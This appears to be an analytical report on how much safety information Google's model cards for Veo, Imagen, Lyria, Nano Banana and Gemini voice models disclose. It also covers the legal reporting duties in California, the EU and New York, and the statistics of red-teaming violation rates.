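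The legislature let developers set the criterion for when a model is "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether a new modality qualifies. Developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report. The report must list output modalities, so adding speech to a Gemini model makes its earlier report incomplete. But a company could reasonably conclude that speech doesn't change the risk of a biological attack. It could also treat the variant as a new model, and then it wouldn't have to decide whether the model was substantially modified.

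SB 53 is clearer than the Seoul commitments about when the duty begins. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might invoke this exception for a small trial, but it would be hard to apply to a launch like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

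The law also affects how far readers can rely on a card. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

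### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't yet apply to any card. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the law closer to California's and give New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules.

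New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026). It requires a transparency report much like California's, with the release date, languages and output modalities, according to *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) from the news site AlgeriaTech. A card written for California may need few changes, but the department's rules could add requirements. Some provisions also differ markedly from California's, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

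### Applying the standards to Veo 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

The table shows how each standard probably applies to Veo 3, from May 2025, and to the speech variant Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, whose card dates from March 2026.

| Standard | Veo 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Probably covered, with no deadline for the report | Covered if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, probably not if it moves |
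| Seoul commitments | Probably not covered | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | Covered if training took over 10²³ FLOP, but no public card required | Probably covered as part of Gemini, but no public card required |
| California's SB 53 | Not in force at launch | Card due by release if training took over 10²⁶ operations and the model is new or substantially modified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

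The three-day wait for the Veo 3 card breached none of these standards. The EU deadline for Veo 3's other documentation depends on when Google first offered the model in the EU, not elsewhere. If it did so before 2 August 2025, the deadline is August 2027.

Veo 3.1 dates from October 2025, and its deadline depends on how Google made it, which the version number doesn't show. If Google trained Veo 3 further, the Commission considers them the same model and the deadline stays the same. If Google did a new large pre-training run, Veo 3.1 is a new model and the duties applied at once.

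Google argues that Flash Live is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that's right, Flash Live didn't advance the frontier when it came out, which weakens the case for applying the Seoul commitments, or the stricter reading of the White House ones, to it. It could still easily be more powerful than the GPT-4 of July 2023.

Under California and EU law, Flash Live's origins matter more than its rank. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and training data, which suggests that the two models share a pre-training run but doesn't prove it. If they do, Flash Live inherits Gemini 3 Pro's computing total under California's rule and its status under the EU's. If California's law applies, Google had to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk by the day of release. The law doesn't specify whether test results from a different model, in this case Gemini 3.1 Pro, are enough.

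Neither card gives the amount of computing used in training, so readers can't confirm which thresholds the models passed. The lowest is 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission considers typical for a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A leading commercial video generator probably exceeds that. It is unknown whether Veo 3 passed 10²⁵ FLOP, or whether Flash Live and its base model passed 10²⁶.

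The AI Office can ask Google for the figure, but the public has no such right under the Act. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state law's definition of a frontier model, and it has to consider whether people outside the company could verify which models that law covers.

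## Reading the safety results for Veo, Imagen and Lyria

California's law doesn't require results on most harms from media generators, so Google largely decides what to publish about them. For its dedicated generators, it has mostly published conclusions without figures. The cards for Veo 2, Imagen 4, Lyria 3 and Veo 3.1 Lite, and the original May 2025 card for Veo 3, give no violation rates (the share of test prompts that lead to forbidden material) or prompt counts for any safety test. Two longer technical reports on Veo explain how Google ran the tests, but the only sample size they give is for a bias test.

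### What each kind of check can show

The team building a model uses development evaluations to guide its work. For Veo, a multimodal classifier automatically flags violations by judging the prompt and the video together. It needs both because, as the Veo 3 report explains, the prompt "image of a pig" is harmless by itself but harmful when the video shows a person from a marginalised group. Development evaluations can show whether one version of a model does better than the last. They are weaker evidence about the finished product, because developers who see the scores can tune the model towards the test.

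Assurance evaluations reduce that problem. A separate team runs them, keeps the test data apart from the data used in training and development, and shares only high-level findings with the developers. Google uses the results when it decides whether to release a model. But the separation isn't complete, because the testers work for Google and the company uses insights from their work in training.

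Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because testers look for weak spots instead of taking a representative sample. It is unclear who red teamed Veo 3. In the model card, Google DeepMind mentions "specialist internal and external teams", but in the longer report Google mentions specialist internal teams and "recruited participants", and calls the exercise internal. For Imagen 4, all the red teamers were internal.

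Only the Veo 2 documents list external evaluation. Google gave a few academic, civil society and commercial groups access to a version of Veo 2 before general release and paid them for their time. The groups designed their own tests, wrote their reports independently and gave Google their prompts and raw data. This is the most independent check in these documents, but Google chose the groups, and they tested some subjects only at a high level.

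The Veo 3 card doesn't list external evaluation. The Veo 3 report mentions "four forms of evaluation" but lists only three. The Veo 2 report has the same sentence with external evaluation as the fourth item, so it looks as if someone deleted the item and forgot to change the number. Google may have dropped external evaluation for Veo 3, or the outside groups may not have finished in time. The missing item doesn't prove that no outsider evaluated the model.

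The Responsibility and Safety Council decides on releases, so a launch implies that the council found the remaining risk acceptable. The cards don't give the council's criteria, so readers can't tell what violation rate would have stopped a launch. Google also tests the applications that contain its models, but the cards don't include the results.

### What Google found in Veo

For Veo 2, Google reported low violation rates in all areas of its content policy, with safety filters applied to both users' inputs and the model's outputs. According to the Veo 2 report, this claim rests on two methods. For videos generated from text, Google used a set of adversarial prompts, written to provoke violations. For videos that start from an image, it did exploratory red teaming because it understood the possible harms less well. The low rates are therefore easier to interpret for text than for images.

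The Veo 3 card contains no such claim. Google DeepMind instead reports that it found "areas of content policy violations and potential abuse" and mitigated "specific issues" before launch. The card doesn't name the areas or indicate how many problems remained.

The evidence doesn't show that Veo 3 was less safe than Veo 2. A model with a low violation rate can still have identifiable weak areas. Google also tested Veo 3 more widely, which can reveal more failures even in a safer model. It used large adversarial prompt sets for image inputs as well as text, and added deepfakes to the policy areas it listed.

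Image inputs are hard to test because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be harmful in combination. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gave starting images to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it write matching prompts that would lead a video model to break one of ten safety rules. The paper describes its test set as the first comprehensive benchmark for video made from an image and text together. If so, Google had no comparable public benchmark when it tested Veo 3 a year earlier.

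Besides the skew towards lighter skin tones, Google DeepMind found that Veo 3 wrongly associated certain terms with particular demographic groups. It passed these findings to its model and product teams but does not report a fix. The Veo 2 report describes the same problem with terms in almost the same words, but the Veo 2 card leaves it out. A reader who compared only the cards would wrongly conclude that the problem first appeared in Veo 3.

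These Veo 3 findings all date from May 2025. Google DeepMind updated the card on 13 January 2026, the same day that *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* (Wong, 2026) announced improvements to videos based on "ingredient images". The timing suggests that the update accompanied the new features, but it doesn't show whether any safety findings changed. The features rely on image inputs, which Google had found harder to test. Anyone assessing Veo 3.1 would need to compare the safety sections of the two versions before relying on the May findings.

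Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) claims no regression from Veo 3.1 and contains no other safety findings. It refers readers to the Veo 3 card even for known limitations.

### What Google found in Imagen and Lyria

Google DeepMind reports that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than Imagen 3" in its development evaluations. *Imagen 3* (2024) described that model as similar to or better than Imagen 2. Neither statement gives a violation rate, so the comparison has no baseline. Small declines could also add up. If Google counted two models as similar when their violation rates differed by half a percentage point, Imagen 4 could be one percentage point worse than Imagen 2 without contradicting either statement.

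Google published less about Imagen 4 than about Imagen 3. For Imagen 3, it reported that fairness results for perceived gender, skin tone and age had improved or stayed the same, and that the assurance evaluations showed improvements in content safety and fairness. The Imagen 4 card gives no assurance evaluation results, even in relative terms.

The Lyria 3 card contains no safety results. Google DeepMind lists automated and human evaluations during development, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, and ethics and safety reviews before release. It also lists safeguards, including filtering of the training data, further training on human feedback, product filters and SynthID, but doesn't report how well they worked. A music generator could imitate a real singer or reproduce copyrighted lyrics. The card reports no test for either, though Google may have tested for both.

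According to its introduction, the card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", but Lyria 3.5 has a separate entry in the index. The entry is dated 29 July 2026, the day Google launched the model in its Flow Music app and promised more realistic vocals (Google, 2026). More realistic vocals could make imitations of singers more convincing, so Lyria 3.5 would need its own safety results even if Google had published results for Lyria 3. According to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, safety filters block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. The existence of these filters doesn't show how often they succeed, for example when a user describes a singer without naming them.

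An unchanged date in the index doesn't prove that a card's text is unchanged. The Lyria 3 card's page is marked as updated in March 2026, but the index still lists the card's date as 18 February.

### What the longer Veo reports add

The Veo 3 report explains the tests behind most of the findings in the May 2025 card, including the card's single sentence on weapons, cybersecurity and self-replication. The table covers the findings on content, bias and deepfakes.

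| Subject | Veo 3 card | Added by the Veo 3 report | Not disclosed in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Google found violations and mitigated some | Policy areas tested, use of filters, separate tests for text and image inputs | Number of prompts, violation rates, areas that failed, problems that remained |
| Appearance of people | Skew towards lighter skin | 140 professions with 16 videos each, sorted by perceived skin tone, age and gender | Size of the skew, results for age and gender |
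| Requests for people from a particular group | Not mentioned | Google tested whether the model follows them | Results |
| Terms wrongly linked to groups | Google found some | The tests were small and qualitative | The terms and the groups |
| Deepfakes | Worse than those from dedicated tools | "Quite good" when made from an image, but hard to control | Tools compared, number of clips, method of judging |

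The bias test is the only one for which the Veo 3 report gives a sample size. Google asked for people in 140 professions and made 16 videos of each, or 2,240 in total. If 70% of the people had light skin, for example, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, assuming every video were independent. Videos of the same profession tend to resemble one another, which widens the margin, but even if all 16 were effectively duplicates it would be about eight points. Google could therefore have published the size of the skew with a reasonable margin of error.

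The figure would also need a baseline, such as the world's population, the product's users or the people who work in each profession. The report doesn't specify which one Google used. The Veo 2 report describes the same test of 140 professions but gives no result for skin tone, so readers can't tell whether the skew was new in Veo 3.

Both reports also discuss the drawbacks of making a model too strict. Google points out that a model could avoid every violation by refusing every request, but would then be useless. A violation rate is therefore most informative alongside the share of harmless requests the system blocks, but Google publishes neither number for Veo.

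### The model and its filters

Google measured the low violation rates for Veo 2 with the model's filters on. The Veo 3 card doesn't mention filters in its findings, but the report confirms that Google also ran the Veo 3 content tests "with safety filtering". These results are useful for people who use Veo through Google's products, which include the filters, but don't show how the model behaves without them.

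Suppose, for example, that testers give 1,000 adversarial prompts to each of two models. The first model makes a forbidden video for 400 of the prompts, and its filters catch 99% of those videos. The second makes one for 40 of the prompts, and its filters catch 90%. In both cases four forbidden videos reach the user, so both systems have a violation rate of 0.4%. But if an attacker finds a way around the filters, the rate rises to 40% for the first model and 4% for the second.

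Filters also vary between customers. Google Cloud checks prompts and input images for Veo against a list of harmful categories, and also checks the finished videos. A developer who receives fewer videos than requested can infer that a filter blocked the rest. Developers can change some settings. For example, the system rejects requests to show children unless the developer has chosen a setting that allows it and the project is on an allowlist. Google used the "recommended" filters in the development evaluations, so the results may not hold for a developer who uses others.

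*VMDT* (2025), an outside set of trust and safety tests for video models, already separates some of these stages. It measures how often a model fails to refuse an unsafe request and, separately, how often it produces harmful content. The two rates can differ because a model may accept a harmful request but make a video too poor or irrelevant to do harm. A later version that makes better videos could be more dangerous even if it refused just as often, and a single rate for Veo with filters on would hide that change.

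### The deepfake finding

A deepfake is a realistic fake of a real person. In the cards for both Veo 2 and Veo 3, Google says that the model can make deepfakes, but that they are worse than those from dedicated tools and that SynthID can partly mitigate the risk. In the reports, which are more specific, Google says that Veo 3's only dangerous capability of note is making "quite good" deepfakes from an image. It adds that these are less controllable than the output of dedicated tools, especially for speech, and that small errors generally make it clear that Veo 3's videos are fake.

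Much of this explanation also appears in the Veo 2 report, including the remark about speech. Veo 2 made silent video, so the remark was presumably about lip movements. Veo 3 produces sound and can make a person talk, so the comparison needed a new test. Google may have run one, since it added deepfakes to the content-safety tests, but readers can't tell because the wording is nearly identical.

A deepfake can do harm even if a dedicated tool would have made a better one, because it only has to convince the people who see it, often on a small screen and in a hurry. A mediocre generator in a popular app may cause more harm than an excellent one that takes skill to install. The comparison can also go out of date as Veo and its rivals improve.

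To check the finding, outsiders would need to know which tools and versions Google compared. A good test would give every tool the same photographs, used with the subjects' consent, and the same number of attempts. Viewers who didn't know where each video came from would then judge whether it was real and whether they recognised the person. The results should include the share of viewers fooled, separately for silent and spoken videos. Google should also report how many requests its filters blocked, because convincing fakes are less of a risk if users can't easily make them.

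One of Google Cloud's filters rejects photorealistic videos of prominent people. It would not cover a fake video of a colleague or classmate, although the filter for sexual content could block a sexual one.

The claim about SynthID needs different evidence. Google would need to report how often the detector finds the watermark after people have compressed, cropped or re-recorded a video, and how often it wrongly flags real footage. Even a perfect detector wouldn't help a victim whose friends watch the video without checking for the watermark.

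### Why missing numbers matter

Google's comparison of Imagen 4 with Imagen 3 doesn't show how often either model breaks the rules. The comparison would hold whether both models did so on 4% of adversarial prompts or on 0.4%. Over 100,000 such prompts, those rates would produce 4,000 and 400 forbidden images, respectively. Even a test of 300 prompts could usually distinguish the two rates, since testers would expect about 12 violations at the higher rate and about one at the lower.

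A test that finds no violations can also be informative if readers know how many prompts it used. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% rate and 300 prompts, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Zero violations in 300 prompts therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the rate near 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar systems, gives the general formula for this bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

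| Independent prompts with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The prompts have to be independent for this to work. If the 300 prompts were 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and the model always responded the same way to every wording of an idea, the test would be only as informative as 30 independent prompts, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

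Tests of this size measure common failures much better than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a test with 520 prompts. A model that violates policy once in 1,000 attempts would pass without a violation about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would do so about 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps distinguish them. A few hundred prompts could therefore show a lot about how often Veo produces gore, but very little about a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts. For the rarest harms, Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

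The same problem affects the claim that Veo 3.1 Lite showed no regression. Suppose the true violation rate was 1% for Veo 3.1 and 2% for Lite, and Google tested each with 300 prompts. Lite would still show no more violations than Veo 3.1 about one time in five. With 3,000 prompts each, that would almost never happen. Without the number of prompts, readers can't judge how large a regression Google could have missed.

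Kaur stresses that a violation rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rules and the sampling method as well as the model. Adversarial prompts should produce far more violations than ordinary use, so a 4% rate in such a test wouldn't mean that 4% of Veo's videos break the rules. Ordinary use also has to be tested separately, because people can get harmful material without asking for it. Google gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore.

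### How much Google should publish

Google has good reasons to keep the cards short. It describes them as a source of "essential, summarized information" for developers, many of whom mainly want to know what a model does and where it fails. Publishing the test prompts would give attackers a list of things to try and weaken future tests, since developers could train their models on the prompts. The attack strategies red teamers discover are even more sensitive.

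Published rates can also mislead because a company that writes difficult prompts can report more violations than one that writes easy prompts, even if its model is safer. Kaur cites research by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that the conditions for validly comparing different systems' red-teaming results are rarely met. If companies expected the public to rank them by these rates, they would have an incentive to make their tests easier.

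These are good arguments for keeping prompts and attack methods private, but much weaker ones for withholding rates and sample sizes. Two lines would be enough for Google to state the number of prompts, the number of violations, whether the filters were on and how it scored the results, without revealing any prompts. The cards already include details like these for quality comparisons, such as the 1,003 prompts in one of those for Veo 3. Google also needed results for both Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 to say that one did as well as or better than the other, so it could publish both rates from the same test. That would avoid most of the problems of comparing different companies.

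Child safety results may need more caution, because publishing a high rate could attract people who want to exploit the weakness. Google could fix the problem before publishing the rate, or publish only an upper bound and the number of prompts used to calculate it.

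## Reading the safety results for Gemini models that produce images, video or speech

Google reports less about harmful output from most Gemini variants than from Veo and Imagen. The Veo 3 card names some problems, and the Imagen 4 card compares the model with its predecessor. The cards for three of the Nano Banana models and two groups of voice models list the kinds of safety checks Google ran but give no results, and they refer readers to the base model's card.

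When reading such a card, it helps to separate what Google reports about the variant from what it borrows from the other card. For each borrowed result, readers need to check whether the test measured the variant's kind of output and whether the variant existed when Google published the result. They can usually settle the second question from the dates in the index.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash Image

The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) lists four kinds of safety check, similar to those for Veo 3: development evaluations, red teaming, assurance evaluations and a review before release. It also lists the six policy categories and six safeguards, which range from filtering the training data to filters in the finished product. The card gives no violation rate, no safety comparison with an earlier image model and no description of a failure.

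The image model's card does include a sentence about refining automated evaluations "to reduce false positives and negatives". The same sentence accompanies a table of results in the Gemini 3 Flash card. The image card has no such table, so the sentence looks like template text. It is weak evidence that Google ran automated safety tests on the image model, but the card doesn't include the results.

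On its product page for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind adds that its safety tests covered child safety and representation, again without results.

Google tested the new model on sets of popular tasks from two earlier Nano Banana models to make sure its output quality wasn't noticeably worse. A safety comparison could work the same way, and Google may well have done one, but the card doesn't include one.

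For more on safety, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card. That card does have figures, all from automated tests:

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Change from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Text | Text | −3.1% |
| Multilingual safety | Prompts in several languages | Text | +0.1% ("non-egregious") |
| Image-to-text safety | Images | Text | −2.3% |
| Tone of refusals | Prompts the model refuses | Text | +3.8% |
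| Unjustified refusals | Borderline prompts | Text | −10.4% |

No row covers generated images, because Gemini 3 Flash only produces text. "Image-to-text safety" is the easiest row to misread. If someone uploads a photo of a classmate and asks for a nude version, an image-to-text test can show whether the model writes something harmful in reply, but not whether Nano Banana 2 would make the picture. Similarly, the multilingual row tests only written answers, so it wouldn't catch a hateful slogan inside a picture, even though Google promotes Nano Banana 2 for making posters with text in several languages.

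The dates lead to the same conclusion. The index dates the Gemini 3 Flash card to 17 December 2025, 71 days before the image model's launch.

In the three safety rows, a minus sign means fewer violations. Google DeepMind calls the scores absolute percentages, which most naturally means percentage points, but gives no starting rate. A text score of −3.1 could be a fall from 40% to 36.9% or from 4% to 0.9%. Since a rate can't fall below zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have broken the rules on at least 3.1% of the text prompts, by the automated count.

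The last row is ambiguous. Its name suggests that a minus sign means fewer needless refusals, but its description refers to the model's ability to answer borderline prompts, so a minus sign could instead mean that this ability declined. The first reading fits better with Google's summary, which describes unjustified refusals as low. Google prints improvements in green and regressions in red, so the colour of the figure should show which reading is correct.

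The Gemini 3 Flash card also describes the results of human red teaming, but without figures. The model met the launch thresholds for child safety and did as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on content safety, and the testing found no "egregious concerns" outside the strict policies. Gemini 3 Flash produces text, and writing about child abuse is a different failure from producing abusive images of children, so an image generator needs its own threshold. The Nano Banana 2 card doesn't say whether that model had to meet one.

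### How far a borrowed result carries over

There is a reasonable case for reusing some results. Google built Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, so the image model probably recognises many of the same harmful requests. According to the web version of its card, the model also produces text, and the reused tests are more relevant to that text than to its images.

However, a model's violation rate can change noticeably with further training, even when its output stays the same. In the June 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google compared two versions of the model, an April preview and the final release, with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

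| Automated test | April preview | Final release | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text violations | +4.1% | +8.7% | 4.6 points |
| Multilingual violations | −0.49% | +1.55% | 2.04 points |
| Image-to-text violations | +9.6% | +12.9% | 3.3 points |

Both versions had the same name, produced only text and were about two months apart. Some of the difference could be noise, since Google expects these scores to vary and gives no sample sizes. Its staff also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that most were false positives or not egregious. Still, adding image generation is a bigger change than going from preview to final release, so there is little reason to assume that Nano Banana 2 has the same violation rate as Gemini 3 Flash.

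Gemini 3 Flash did better on text and image prompts than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this is a weaker result than it sounds because the June 2025 card shows that 2.5 Flash had done worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash. In that card, Google explained that it had trained 2.5 Flash to follow instructions more closely and that new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones had wrongly refused. Readers can't add the two changes together to compare Gemini 3 Flash with 2.0 Flash, because Google revised the tests and warns against comparing results across cards.

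### The other Nano Banana models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, lists the same four kinds of check, six policy categories and six safeguards as the Nano Banana 2 card. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Nano Banana 2 Lite), published seven months later, lists them too. None of the three cards includes numerical safety results, though all include many Elo scores for quality.

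| Model | Elo scores in its card | Safety figures in its card | Base model's card | Time between the two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 78 | None | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 2 days |
| Nano Banana 2 | 62 | None | Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December 2025 | 71 days |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 130 | None | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3 March 2026 | 119 days |

The dates make it very unlikely that the base cards for Nano Banana 2 and 2 Lite contain tests of the image models. The dates don't settle the question for Nano Banana Pro, because Google published its base card, the Gemini 3 Pro card, only two days earlier and could have tested both models by then. A reader would have to check that card for a row with images as the output.

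Readers also have to search further for Nano Banana 2 Lite's safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) describes a model that Google in turn built on Gemini 3 Pro, for high-volume tasks such as translation and classification.

Besides their safety text, the three image cards share a list of six weaknesses, in nearly identical words, from blurry small text to confusion of left and right. Related models can have the same weaknesses, so the lists may well be accurate, but the repetition makes them poor evidence that Google examined each model afresh. None of the six weaknesses concerns bias or harmful content. Google reported a skew towards lighter skin tones in the Veo 3 card, but readers of the Nano Banana cards can't tell whether those models share it.

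The joint card from September 2025 is the one to check for the first Nano Banana. The violation figures in the June version cover only text output, not images.

Nano Banana 2.1 has its own card, dated 6 October 2026. The quickest way to check its safety results is to look for a test of image outputs, or at least a safety comparison with Nano Banana 2. A reference to a general Gemini model probably can't replace either, since even Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, produces only text, according to Google DeepMind.

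### Measured skills and unmeasured safety in the voice models

The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has the same imbalance between quality and safety. It reports results from three capability benchmarks. Audio MultiChallenge tests whether a model can follow instructions, stay consistent and keep track of earlier remarks in a long spoken conversation, including when the speaker corrects themselves. Flash Live scored 36.1%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 at 34.7%. It scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 recorded questions.

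The safety section gives no results. It lists the six policy categories and three kinds of check: evaluations during and after training, human evaluations by specialist teams, and a review before release. The introduction to the list of checks mentions red teaming, but the list itself omits both red teaming and assurance evaluations, which appear in the image cards. Google DeepMind describes the list as incomplete, so it may have done both.

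The supplementary file doesn't help either. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) covers the same three capability benchmarks and no safety tests.

If Google published a safety rate for Flash Live, it would also have to specify how long the model could think before answering. The scores above come from the "high" thinking setting. At the "minimal" setting, the model scored 26.8% on Audio MultiChallenge and 70.5% on Big Bench Audio. Developers have good reason to use "minimal" because it cuts the response time from 2.98 to 0.96 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. With less reasoning, the model might miss more harmful requests or refuse more often, and finding out which would require testing both settings.

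For risks and safeguards, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which is dated 18 November 2025 in the index. That is four months before the Flash Live card, so it almost certainly doesn't include results for Flash Live's speech.

### Voice drift in Gemini 3.5 Audio

The cards for Gemini 3.5 Audio contain the most specific description of a voice problem. In the June 2026 version, which covered only the live translator, Google DeepMind used the term "voice drift" for changes in the output voice during a session. It measured drift as a speech quality problem, along with choppy audio and unwanted sounds, but didn't publish a rate.

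In the June card, Google DeepMind also warned that voices might "change gender". It dropped this warning from the August version but kept the ones about voices that shift or get stuck. Google may have fixed the problem, or an editor may have decided that "shift" already covered it.

Voice drift can confuse people listening to an interpreter, who use the voice to tell who is speaking. If the model gives a patient and a relative the same voice, a doctor could attribute one person's answer to the other. A drifting voice could also come to resemble a real person, such as the user who has just spoken to the model. Google's description of its metric covers whether the voice changes, but not whether it starts to sound like a particular person.

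Google also warns that the translator can struggle to detect the language of people with non-native accents. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group for this kind of problem, but the card gives no error rate for any accent. For the transcription models, Google lists hallucinations as a general limitation of such models. A hallucination in a transcript can attribute words to a real person who never said them.

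The August version also describes safety testing differently, though neither version gives any safety figures. The June version listed only evaluations during and after training, and a pre-release review that included human evaluation of the final model. The August version mentions red teaming and lists human evaluations by specialist teams as a separate check. Google may have done more testing, or it may have changed the wording to match its other cards.

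### Voice-specific risks

A model that speaks and listens can cause harm in ways that a text model can't. It could imitate someone's voice, identify a speaker who wants to stay anonymous, or guess a person's ethnicity or health from their voice. Users may also become emotionally reliant on a voice that seems to understand them. OpenAI has tested some of its voice models for several of these risks.

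Google's cards for Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio don't report a safety test for any of the four.

| Risk | Closest material in the two cards | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a real person's voice | Voice drift, as a quality problem | How often listeners or speaker-recognition software match the output to a real person |
| Identifying a speaker | None | How often the model names a private person from a recording |
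| Inferring traits from a voice | Accent identification, as a skill | How often the model guesses at ethnicity, health or other traits |
| Emotional reliance | None | Changes in users' habits and wellbeing over weeks or months |

The six policy categories don't mention any of these risks either. A voice model could therefore score perfectly on a test of all six and still copy a user's voice. The categories would cover some imitations, such as one made to harass someone, but a friendly reply in a copy of the user's voice would pass.

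The Flash Live card lists accent identification as one of five skills that Big Bench Audio measures. The score of 95.9% covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is with accents. The chart in the same card labels it "Speech Reasoning", which doesn't fit the description well. A separate accent score wouldn't settle the safety question either, because a model needs to cope with accents to understand people. The risk comes when it tells an employer where a job applicant seems to be from.

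Emotional reliance is the hardest of the four to test before launch, because it can take weeks to develop. Google's product claims also suggest it more strongly than the other three. The Decoder reported that Google promoted Flash Live as better at detecting pitch and emotions and uses it for live conversations in the Gemini app. In the card, Google describes the model's responses as "human-like". These features make reliance a more pressing question than it would be for a transcription tool, though they don't prove that people will become dependent on the model.

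Google has since released four more voice models, which share the Gemini 3.8 Audio card of 24 September 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented the two conversational models as Google's most advanced yet. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) called the two text-to-speech models Google's most expressive. The test for voice imitation matters more when models are more expressive.

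Text-to-speech models, unlike conversational models, also need a test of whether they would read a threat or a fake emergency call aloud. A test of what Gemini writes can't show this, because text-to-speech models read out text that someone else has written. It is therefore worth checking whether the Gemini 3.8 Audio card reports separate results for the two kinds of model.

### What the Gemini 2.5 card covers on native audio

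The June 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash has no safety results for native audio. It describes a model that accepts audio but produces only text, and its safety table has no row for audio prompts.

The nearest thing is a sentence about assurance evaluations, which Google says cover its content policies and "modality-specific risk areas". Google reports that the model performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety. The card doesn't specify the modalities or the risks, so readers can't tell whether they include, for example, hidden instructions in a recording. The June results can't be about the two native audio versions in the Flash Live card, which date from September and December 2025.

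The Gemini 2.5 technical report covers the whole series, so a safety result in it is evidence about native audio only if the tested model produced speech itself. The result applies to the September or December version only if Google tested that version.

### Gemini Omni Flash and edited speech

The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash has no safety figures either, but it does describe how Google DeepMind responded to a specific risk. The model can change what people say in an existing video, so the company restricted this ability "for now" while it worked out how to offer it safely.

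Editing speech in a real video poses a different problem from the deepfakes in the Veo cards. Google argued that small errors usually reveal Veo 3's fakes, but an edited video can keep the real person's face, clothes and surroundings, so it may contain far fewer errors. Changing one word, such as "did" to "didn't", could reverse the meaning of a statement.

Unlike a watermark, the restriction can stop someone from making the fake. The card doesn't say whether the model refuses these edits, a separate filter blocks them, or some users have access anyway, so it's unclear how well the restriction works. Google also restricts the ability only "as part of editing videos". The model can make new videos from images, audio and other videos, so a user might try to generate a new clip of the person instead. Google's other filters may block that, but the card doesn't describe what they cover.

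A useful test would include both routes. Testers could take videos of consenting participants, try several ways of changing what they say, and count the successes. The attempts should include requests that sound harmless, such as dubbing a clip into another language or correcting a slip of the tongue. A broad restriction would block these uses too, so the test would show which legitimate uses people lose as well as where the restriction fails.

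Google says the rest of its safety work addresses deliberate misuse and failures when people use the model innocently. It lists evaluations during and after training, human red teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red teaming and a review before release. The list omits assurance evaluations, but it isn't meant to be complete.

The other safeguards are filters, SynthID and varied captions for the training material. Google wrote the captions to help the model represent a wide range of concepts accurately. That might reduce stereotypes in its videos, but the card includes no test of whether it did. The card also refers to Google's rules for users instead of the six policy categories. Those rules prohibit sexually explicit, violent, hateful and misleading uses, among others, but they apply to users' conduct and aren't evidence of what the model will refuse.

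Google updated this card on 27 August 2026 and published another for Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. It is unclear whether either card includes safety figures or changes the restriction on speech. The May card for Omni Flash lists audio as an input, but Google Cloud lists audio as "not supported" for the preview of Omni 1.1 Flash. Developers using the preview therefore can't supply a separate recording of someone's voice. They can upload a video, though, and it is unclear from the listing what the model can do with the video's soundtrack.

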